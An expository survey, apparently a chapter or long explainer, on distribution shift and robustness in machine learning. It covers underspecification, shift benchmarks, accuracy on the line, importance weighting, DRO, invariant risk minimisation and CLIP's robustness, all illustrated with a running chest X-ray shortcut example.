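Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about what stays fixed. Covariate shift and label shift each assume that one conditional probability stays constant. Another option is to limit which new conditions can occur. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes an earlier analysis in which an adversary chooses the new conditions, but only from mixtures of conditions on a fixed list. A hospital could rely on such a result if its patients and equipment were a mixture of those at hospitals already in the training data. The training data cannot confirm this, so someone would have to establish it from knowledge of the hospitals.

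### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The two-cue classifier fails because the most accurate rule for its training data uses a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

A small change to the X-ray example produces underspecification. Suppose the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of the training cases, as the opacity does. The marker rule and the opacity rule are then equally accurate, and no combination of the cues does better. Ordinary training doesn't favour either rule, so the result may depend on the random numbers that start the training. At the new hospital, the opacity rule is still right in 80% of cases, but the marker rule is right in only 50%. Unlike in the original example,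 the developer could have had the safer rule without losing any accuracy on the test data.

D'Amour and colleagues show how large the differences can be with a standard epidemic model that has two parameters: the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine only that rate, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the fitting started.

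They found a similar problem in real genetic data. People who build models to predict a trait from a person's genes usually choose one genetic variant to represent each cluster of closely correlated variants. The researchers built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed in these choices and trained them on a mostly British population in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The models performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on the "non-British" group. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Choosing the best model on British data would therefore have barely helped find the best one for the other group.

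For deep networks, they retrained the same design several times with small changes, such as a different random seed, and checked that the test scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary test scores miss. A stress test may compare results across subgroups, use data that differ from the original data in a specified way, or alter single inputs to check whether the output changes when it should not. They found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A hospital that has tested one trained copy of a model therefore cannot assume that a retrained copy with the same score will be equally safe.

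### Building a benchmark for changed conditions

A shift benchmark holds out whole hospitals, cameras, regions or periods for testing, instead of splitting its data at random. WILDS, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this design to practical tasks. In its Camelyon17 dataset, a model must find tumours in tissue from a hospital left out of the training data, where laboratories stain and photograph the tissue differently. TableShift, from 2023, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data, in fields such as health care, finance and education.

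Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, built a benchmark for software that predicts the movements of road users around a self-driving car. They took about 45,000 existing traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and described each scene by one property, such as how dangerous it was for the car. They trained models on ordinary scenes and tested them on the held-out extremes. In one of the three tests, they chose scenes with many road users that did not affect the car, then deleted those road users. Ideally, this would not change the predictions for the car.

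The table gives average changes across five models, relative to familiar scenes. A predicted collision is a predicted path that comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

| Held-out scenes | Error in final position | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Irrelevant road users deleted | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Most dangerous for the car | +10.9% | +25.6% |
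| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Of the three shifts, the dangerous scenes increased position error the least, but they were the only ones that made predicted collisions more common. Comparing the shifts by position error alone would therefore have missed the most worrying one.

Navarro and colleagues combine the results into two scores, both based on the ratio

reference error / model error.

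The quality score compares a model with a simple one that uses only the car's own past movement. The stability score compares it with the same design trained and tested on a random split. Each score is the geometric mean of the ratios for familiar and held-out scenes, averaged over the error measures and the three shifts. The simple model had the best stability because it had little accuracy to lose, and a model called AutoBot had the worst. AutoBot's predicted collisions rose by 45% in the dangerous scenes, compared with 27% for Wayformer, the model with the highest quality score. But the level after the shift matters more to a car maker than the percentage change, and AutoBot still predicted collisions in only 3.2% of those scenes, compared with 6.6% for Wayformer.

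Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark and attribute all the differences to the shift. Given the work on underspecification, some of the differences between models might instead come from a lucky or unlucky training run.

### When accuracy rises together

The Ben-David bound limits how far performance can fall, but it does not predict where in that range a model will end up. Miller and colleagues found that the outcome was often remarkably predictable. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy after a shift. In many cases the points lay close to a line:

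Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b.

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. On this scale, a straight line relating accuracy before and after the shift explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models tested on a new version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on later satellite images. Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but the models that were best before it were also best afterwards, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

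If accuracy on the line holds, improving a model's accuracy on familiar data should also improve its accuracy under changed conditions. Other results supported this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training methods on DomainBed, a set of seven datasets with changed conditions, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed to handle such changes. Many researchers took accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful shortcuts were rare in practice.

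There were exceptions from the start. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The variation remained after averaging each design over ten training runs.

The X-ray rules show the opposite of accuracy on the line, because the marker rule is more accurate before the shift and less accurate after it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in trained networks in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They used satellite images in which the region was misleadingly linked to the label, and replaced many of the training labels with wrong ones. When the networks memorised the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy elsewhere. The relationship was positive with correct labels, and weaker but still positive when training with wrong labels stopped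 before the networks had memorised them.

Their explanation is that a model has to use irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels, and the shift then changes those features. More data may not help, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels has more of them to memorise. In their simulations with a linear model, larger noisy datasets improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it after the shift. Their theorem also has to assume that something stays fixed, here the truly relevant features.

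### Benchmarks that cannot expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern reflects the benchmarks more than the models. A benchmark can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut fails badly enough in the test data. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen had earlier stated one such condition, that the link between the misleading cue and the label must reverse or weaken enough.

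The X-ray example shows how weak such a benchmark can be. Suppose the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of cases at the test hospital. The marker rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, but it still ranks above the opacity rule, which scores 80%. The opacity rule would rank first only if the marker agreed in fewer than 80% of cases. A developer who used this benchmark to choose a model would pick the one that fails at the new hospital.

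Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the pattern, which makes those datasets unsuitable for testing whether a method avoids shortcuts. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, illustrates the danger with a collection of lung images. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat it. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, but a test set full of treated patients would not show this.

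Accuracy on the line implies that a benchmark fails the conditions, but its absence doesn't show that the benchmark meets them, since wrong labels can also break the pattern. The pattern is good news for someone whose system will face only the shift in the benchmark, but it is misleading as evidence about other shifts.

Averaging over a whole benchmark can also hide a subset that would make a suitable test. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used their method, OODSelect, to search for a subset of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. For chest X-rays, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on images from a new source was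 0.86 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%).

The two figures are compatible if the remaining images affect the overall result enough. Suppose model B is better than model A on familiar data. On 77% of the new images, A scores 80% and B scores 78%. On the other 23%, A scores 40% and B scores 70%. Overall, B scores 76% and A scores 71%, even though B scores lower on the larger group.

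The subsets were much smaller in some datasets. They made up about half of a collection of online comments and a quarter of one set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of PACS, a set of drawings and paintings.

A search for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers chose the subsets using some models and measured the correlation on others. The pattern weakened but persisted when the two groups of models had different network designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the chosen subsets are not just collections of hard cases. This is good evidence that better models consistently do worse on these examples, but weaker evidence that shortcuts are the reason. Wrong labels in the test data could have a similar effect, because a better model would more often give the true answer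 and be marked wrong, though this is unlikely to explain 77% of a dataset. The researchers linked the chest X-ray subset to certain conditions, such as disorders of the lining of the lungs, but their attempts to describe other subsets automatically gave inconsistent results.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that a correlation is not misleading if it holds on average across new conditions. They reply that it can still harm the people for whom it fails. The figure that matters depends on the decision. A health service comparing total errors might choose model B, but a clinic that mostly sees patients like those in the subset should choose A.

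### Which shifts are common in tabular data

Much of this evidence comes from images, which often contain everything needed to find the right label. A photograph of a zebra, for example, shows a zebra wherever it was taken. A table contains only what someone chose to record, so two people with the same age, job and education may have different incomes in different states because of local wages or prices that the table leaves out. Concept shift should therefore be more common in tabular data, and there is some evidence that it is. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that changes in p(y | x) were the most common kind of natural shift in the five tabular datasets they examined. They warn that findings from benchmarks dominated by covariate shift may not hold for such changes.

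The TableShift researchers instead emphasised changes in how common each label was. Across their 15 tasks, larger changes went with larger losses of accuracy. Both findings can be true, since a change in an unrecorded cause can alter both the overall rate of an outcome and its rate among people with the same recorded features. Neither collection is a random sample of the places where organisations use tabular models, so the results do not show how common each kind of shift is in general.

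If p(y | x) may have changed, a local check needs correct labels from the new setting, though a small number is sometimes enough. With 50 confirmed diagnoses at the new hospital, the two-cue classifier would be right in about 25 cases, compared with about 47 expected from its original test score.

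## Training methods meant to withstand changed conditions

Fifty confirmed diagnoses can show that the two-cue classifier has failed at a new hospital, but a developer would rather train one that works there. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will use any cue that lowers its average error. Researchers have proposed many alternative training methods, which change either the quantity that training minimises or the data. Each depends on its own assumption about how future conditions will differ.

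### Giving some cases more weight

Importance weighting multiplies the error on each training case by

w(x, y) = p(x, y in use) / p(x, y in training).

A case that will be ten times as common in use as in training counts ten times as much. The weighted average error equals the expected error in use, provided that the training data includes every kind of case that occurs in use.

In the X-ray example, the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 950 of the 1,000 training images and disagrees in 50. At the new hospital the two groups are equally large, so the weights are 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 for images where the marker agrees and 0.50/0.05 = 10 for images where it disagrees.

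| Rule | Marker agrees | Marker disagrees | Ordinary average | Weighted average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Follow the opacity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Weighted training selects the opacity rule. In the full formula, the marker's coefficient falls from 2.944 to 0 and the opacity's stays at 1.386.

The covariate-shift correction failed on this problem because it weighted images by their appearance alone, whereas the weights above also depend on the diagnosis. To set them, the engineer must know which training images carry a marker, what each patient's diagnosis was, and how often the marker will agree with the diagnosis at the new hospital. Unlabelled images from that hospital can't supply the last figure, but a rough estimate is enough. The weights above count an image from the small group 19 times as much as one from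 the large group, and the opacity decides every diagnosis as long as this ratio is between 4.75 and 76. Below that range the classifier still follows the marker, and above it the classifier learns to diagnose the opposite of what the marker suggests.

The method also uses the data less efficiently, because 50 images now supply half of the total weight. By the standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted images are about as informative as 190 unweighted ones. Weighting also has little effect on a large network that can memorise all 1,000 images, because the network then makes almost no errors for the weights to multiply.

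### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does not require a forecast of the new conditions. The developer chooses a set U of distributions that the model should be able to handle, called the uncertainty set, and training minimises the worst expected loss within it:

minimise over f the maximum over P in U of E_P[loss(f(x), y)].

As *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) points out, this assumes that the conditions in use fall inside the set. But a very large set is also risky. Suppose U contains every distribution that results from changing the cues in up to 45% of the training images. It then includes the new hospital, where the marker's agreement has fallen by 45 points, but also a hospital where the opacity's agreement has fallen by the same amount. The worst-case accuracy is 50% for the marker rule and 35% for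 the opacity rule, so DRO would choose the marker rule.

Another version scores a model only on the training cases where it does worst, such as the worst fifth. It would also choose the marker, because the marker rule is wrong on a quarter of its worst fifth, while the opacity rule is wrong on all of its worst fifth. Neither version accounts for the marker being more likely to fail than the opacity.

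Group DRO supplies that information by dividing the training data into groups and letting only their shares vary. The worst mixture always consists entirely of one group, so the objective becomes

minimise over f the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g.

The marker rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and the opacity rule has 80%, so group DRO selects the opacity rule. The engineer does not need to know the mix of the two groups at the new hospital, because the opacity rule is right in 80% of cases for any mix. But someone has to assign each training image to a group, and the guarantee does not cover a clinic whose poor scanner makes the opacity unreliable.

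Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the usual training procedure for group DRO. At each step, it uses all the groups and increases the weight of those with high losses, which makes training more stable than using only the worst group. They also warn that a large network can memorise a small group. In the X-ray example, it could memorise the 50 exceptions and rely on the marker for every new patient. The training loss would be low in both groups, but the worst-group accuracy on new patients would be close to zero. Developers therefore combine group DRO with measures against memorisation, such as stopping training early.

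Some methods try to avoid needing group labels. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. If the first model follows the marker, its errors are exactly the 50 images in the small group. But researchers often still use group labels to choose between versions of a model. In the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even methods that trained without group labels used them for this choice. Delzer and Bender found that a small group also makes the choice unreliable. If the engineer held back 100 X-rays for it, only about five would come from the small group, and each would change the group's measured accuracy by 20 points.

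Results on tabular data suggest that the group labels matter. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports tests on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person has a high income, with education levels in varying proportions. DRO without groups did not help the worst group. Group DRO raised that group's accuracy to about 40–45%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. The paper's method, which also allows for uncertainty about the distribution within each group, reached 60–63%.

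*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests three versions of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) on five datasets, without true group labels. An ordinary network scored 44.7 on the worst group and 72.1 on average. The DRO versions scored between 43.2 and 47.8 on the worst group, but only 69 to 70 on average. XGBoost, an ordinary method that combines many decision trees, scored 46.0 on the worst group, higher than two of the three DRO versions, and 72.9 on average, slightly above the ordinary network.

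### Looking for a rule that stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for a representation φ of the input on which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every environment:

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘φ), where w also minimises Rₑ(w∘φ) for each environment e.

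Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose the X-ray developer adds an equal number of images from a second hospital, where the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of cases. The best coefficient for the marker is 2.944 at the first hospital and 1.735 at the second, while the best coefficient for the opacity is 1.386 at both. No single classifier that uses the marker is best at both hospitals, so IRM keeps only the opacity. Ordinary training on the pooled images would give the marker a coefficient of 2.197, and the classifier would still follow it.

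If the marker were equally reliable at both hospitals, IRM would not discard it. The method therefore assumes that the training environments already differ in whatever will change later, and that some useful relationship holds in all of them.

The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which minimises

Σ [ Rₑ(f) + λ × (dRₑ(s × f)/ds at s = 1)² ].

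The derivative shows whether multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the penalty is positive. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski, shows serious weaknesses in IRM by analysing a model in which some features are reliable and others are misleading. With linear classifiers, IRM needs more environments than there are misleading features, so if an X-ray contains dozens of clues to its origin, IRM could need dozens of environments. With nonlinear classifiers, one that almost satisfies IRM's penalty on the training data can still behave like an ordinarily trained classifier when new data differ enough from the training data, which is the situation IRM was meant to handle.

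Pritish Kamath and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that IRMv1 can fail even with two binary cues. Suppose instead that the opacity in the X-ray example agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases, the labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is squared error. The best rule that uses only the opacity outputs +0.8 or −0.8. A second rule also takes its sign from the opacity, but its output has magnitude 0.96 when the cues agree and 0.29 when they conflict. Both rules have zero penalty at every hospital, however reliable the marker is there. The second has a lower loss at both training hospitals, so IRMv1 ranks it above the first. The two rules make the same diagnoses, but the second rule's confidence still depends on the marker.

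Kartik Ahuja and colleagues have defended the idea in a more limited form. In 2020 they compared IRM with ordinary training under different kinds of shift. Neither had a clear advantage under covariate shift. When the label causes some of the features, as a disease causes signs in an image, ordinary training can remain wrong no matter how much data it has, while IRM can approach the right rule. In 2021 they showed that invariance alone is not enough for many classification problems. Also limiting how much information the representation carries fixes some of the failures, but only if the possible shifts are restricted. These results show that IRM can work under stated conditions, but they don't give a developer a way to check whether a set of hospital images meets those conditions.

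IRM also lowers accuracy when conditions stay the same. At the original hospital, discarding the marker reduces accuracy from 95% to 80%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) suggests keeping such cues but using them differently in each environment. It proves that when p(y | x) differs between environments, a classifier that also uses information about the environment can do better than a single classifier trained on pooled data. For the X-rays, this would mean a separate marker coefficient for each hospital. At a new hospital, the developer would need to know something about the hospital that predicts how reliable its markers are.

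### Changing the data or only the last layer

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of the inputs with the labels unchanged. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way to remove features, because a model learns to ignore whatever the alterations vary. If an engineer pastes the marker onto a random half of the X-rays and erases it from the rest, the marker agrees with the diagnosis half the time and gets a coefficient of zero.

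To do this, the engineer must know about the marker and be able to edit it without leaving traces, but doesn't need to know anything about the new hospital. Erasing the metal token from the images that Zech and colleagues studied would have left many other clues. General-purpose alterations, such as random cropping, flipping and colour changes, help only if they happen to disrupt the cue that will later fail.

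Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer of a network, which combines the features computed by earlier layers into an output. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned to detect the relevant signs through ordinary training, and that the last layer gives too much weight to the shortcut. The developer assembles a small dataset with equal numbers from each group and retrains the last layer on it. In the two-cue classifier, this sets the marker's coefficient to zero and leaves the opacity's at 1.386. If the earlier layers of a real network had never learned to detect the opacity, retraining the last layer could not recover it.

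Retraining one layer takes little computation, and Delzer and Bender describe the method as fast and easy to implement. Its main constraint is the size of the smallest group. They define groups by class and shortcut, which gives four in the X-ray example. Only 25 of the 1,000 images show pneumonia without a marker, and another 25 show a marker without pneumonia, so a balanced set can contain at most 100 images, 25 from each group. The method also works better if the developer keeps these images out of the original training, which leaves even fewer exceptions for the network to learn from.

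### Protection against small changes to the input

Adversarial training protects against a different danger, which is that someone could change an image slightly, perhaps invisibly, to alter the output. It minimises the average over the training data of

maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y),

where δ is the change and ε limits its size. Each training step has to search for a damaging change before correcting the model, so training usually takes several times as much computation. Such a search can miss the worst change. Certified methods instead prove that no change within the limit can alter the output.

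A certificate is easy to calculate for the two-cue classifier. If each cue can change by at most ε, the score changes by at most 4.33 × ε. Every score is at least 1.56 from zero, so changing each cue by up to 0.35 cannot reverse any diagnosis. The certificate covers every image at the new hospital, including the half that are misdiagnosed, because it guarantees only that changes of this size leave the diagnosis the same.

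The shift at the new hospital is also far outside the limit, because a marker that appears or disappears changes its cue by 2. A different scanner can also visibly change most of an image. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, rarely carried over to natural shifts.

### How the methods compare with ordinary training

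By 2020, many papers reported that specialised methods had beaten ordinary training, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks under equal conditions to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives. These included IRM and a form of group DRO that treats each source of images as a group. They also included CORAL, which makes the average and spread of a network's internal features similar across sources. None of the eight beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

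| Method | Seven datasets, settings chosen on familiar sources | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on familiar sources | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers could choose its settings using data from the test source, which a developer would not have. A model that uses colour scores better on familiar sources than one that ignores it, so choosing by accuracy on those sources favours settings that make IRM ineffective. The X-ray developer would have the same problem, because the marker rule scores higher on held-back images.

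Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed the strength of their baseline to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, which might help other methods too. They did not claim that improvement was impossible. If Salaudeen and colleagues are right that many of these benchmarks cannot reveal reliance on a shortcut, a tie between methods on them is also weak evidence about whether those methods rely on the hospital marker.

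*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers an explanation for the ties, which is that a penalty may reduce the gap in error between familiar and new conditions but raise the error in both. The paper proposes minimising the penalty only among models with the lowest training error. This could help when the marker and the opacity are equally accurate in training, because the method could then select a model that uses the opacity. It would fail in the original X-ray example, because every model with the lowest training error there follows the marker.

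Recent comparisons are mostly consistent with DomainBed, but some report larger gains. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no training objective was significantly better than ordinary training overall, and that several were significantly worse in one of its two settings.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains, although their own figures vary more than that suggests:

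| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activities (video, sound and motion) | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in speech | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

A gain of eight points on motor faults would matter to an engineer, but it is hard to know which method to use because, as Dong and colleagues emphasise, none was consistently best. MBCD did best on kitchen activities when the models had only video and sound, but came last on motor faults, slightly below ordinary training.

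A weak baseline can also make progress look larger. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports scores on the PACS pictures of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM, and 85.5% and 86.4% for the newer methods Fishr and SAGM. But ordinary training had already reached 85.7% in the DomainBed study. The experimental set-ups may differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the 1.9-point difference between the two baselines is larger than Fishr's apparent gain over ordinary training (1.7 points) and nearly three-quarters of SAGM's (2.6 points).

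### When theory favours robust training

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived bounds for a model trained on a finite sample from a source S and used on a target T. The bounds limit its excess loss, meaning its loss on T above the lowest loss achievable there. They use the Wasserstein distance d, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases in S to turn them into T. The uncertainty set for DRO contains every distribution within a radius r of the training data. Apart from terms that shrink as the sample grows, the bounds are

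ordinary training: L × d + G,

DRO: L × max(d − r, 0) + Λ(r) + G.

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a case changes. G is the lowest achievable loss on S minus the lowest achievable loss on T, and no training method affects it. Λ(r) is the loss that caution can add, measured as the most by which the loss of the best rule for S could rise within the radius.

More data from S does not reduce L × d, because it adds no information about T. DRO can remove this term if its radius r is at least d, and its bound is then lower if Λ(r) is less than L × d. In theory, DRO therefore has the advantage when the shift is large, r is close to d and Λ(r) is small. A radius smaller than d leaves part of the shift uncovered, while increasing it beyond d raises Λ(r) without further benefit.

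Li and colleagues also study robust satisficing, in which the developer accepts a training loss up to ε above the minimum and looks for the rule whose loss rises most slowly as conditions change. Its bound is k × d + ε + G, where k is that rate of increase and is at most L. This is lower than the bound for ordinary training when the shift d exceeds ε/(L − k).

These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. Li and colleagues give an example in which every training case has the value z = 1, the model chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, and so does DRO for any radius below 1, so DRO provides no extra protection. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 chooses x = 0.4. If z changes to 3, its loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for the other two methods. If z stays at 1, its loss is 0.6, compared with zero for the others.

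In their simulations, a company decides how much stock to order before demand is known. In one, the company sells two products, and running out of the second costs more. An unrestricted Wasserstein set would again have given the same answer as ordinary training, so the researchers allowed only the average demand to change. They gave both robust methods the size of the shift but not its direction. DRO led the company to order more of the second product, which saved money when demand for that product rose but could lose money when demand for the first rose instead. Robust satisficing did worse than ordinary training overall.

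In another simulation, ten stores faced rising demand, and the methods were given the direction of the change but not its size. When the assumed increase was too small, both robust methods generally cost less than ordinary training, which ordered too little. When the assumed increase was too large and early orders were cheap, DRO ordered far too much and cost substantially more than ordinary training.

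## What training on very broad data solves and leaves unsolved

Every specialised training method relies on a guess about how future conditions will differ. An alternative is to train on so many conditions that few unfamiliar ones remain. Foundation models, large models that developers train on very broad data and then use for many tasks, are the main test of this idea. If broad data alone made them robust, much of the research on specialised methods would be unnecessary.

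Suppose, in the X-ray example, that the developer adds an equal number of images from the new hospital, where the marker agrees with the diagnosis in half of the cases. The developer does not need to know that the marker exists to do this. In the pooled data the marker agrees in 72.5% of cases, so ordinary training gives it a coefficient of ln(0.725/0.275) = 0.969. The opacity's coefficient is still 1.386, which is larger, so the opacity now decides every diagnosis, and the classifier is right in 80% of cases at both hospitals.

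But the new hospital is now part of the training data, so the classifier's success there is no longer evidence that it will work in unfamiliar places. The same classifier would be right only half the time at the clinic whose poor scanner makes the opacity uninformative.

### CLIP and effective robustness

A model that is better overall will usually also do better after a shift, so higher accuracy on shifted data doesn't prove greater robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a measure called effective robustness:

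ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy after the shift, and β is the accuracy after the shift of ordinary models that match f on the standard test. Researchers estimate β by fitting a line to the accuracies of many ordinary models, which works when accuracy before and after the shift rises together. If ordinary models score 70% on the standard test and 58% after the shift, a new model that scores 70% and 64% has an effective robustness of six percentage points.

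Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can raise ρ, because guessing is equally bad under all conditions, so a positive ρ is not always an improvement. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a technique raises acc₂ itself, which they call relative robustness. Of the techniques they examined, only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped with several natural shifts. The gains on new photographs were mostly one or two points, and one model trained on 300 million images showed none.

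A year later, OpenAI's CLIP did much better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot use because it needs no training examples from the benchmark. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original ImageNet test, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points for most ImageNet models and about 6 for CLIP.

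### Where the gains came from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so it was unclear which difference explained its success. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the amount of data, the kind of data, learning from captions, the captions used for classification, and the training objective.

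To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained one model on the images and text, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness as other ImageNet models, far below CLIP's. In the reverse experiment, a CLIP model trained on nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs averaged 19.9% accuracy on shifted test sets. A second network, trained on the photographs alone and then on simple labels for about a ninth of them, averaged 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. Captions therefore mattered mainly because they made it easy to collect varied images without labelling them by hand.

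The other possible explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed, which left only the kind of data it was trained on. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so size alone was not the cause. Rewording the captions at classification time helped no more than mixing in random guesses, and training objectives like CLIP's helped little or not at all when the training images came from ImageNet.

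These results are the main evidence for the view that scale makes special robustness methods unnecessary. The specialised methods in DomainBed barely improved on ordinary training, while broad data brought large gains on several shifts at once without anyone having to name the shortcut or label the groups. A defender of scale can also argue that a system works if its training data cover the conditions users will meet, so it doesn't matter whether CLIP "really" generalises to sketches or has simply seen many of them.

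### Taking the familiar images away

This defence depends on the training data covering the test cases, so researchers have tried removing that coverage. Near-duplicates of test images seem to matter little. Radford and colleagues searched for them in CLIP's training data across 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with about 200 million captioned web images from the public LAION collection. They removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would have scored about 14%, so an effective robustness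 of roughly 31 points remained. The researchers concluded that scale and diversity had taught CLIP more general features.

But removing the sketches closest to the test images leaves other sketches behind. If the test contains a drawing of a dog, a model may still have learned from thousands of drawings of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that a similarly filtered dataset still held at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, and built a training set of 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They then trained CLIP models on this set and on others of the same size, and tested them on benchmarks that they had cleaned in the same way:

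| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
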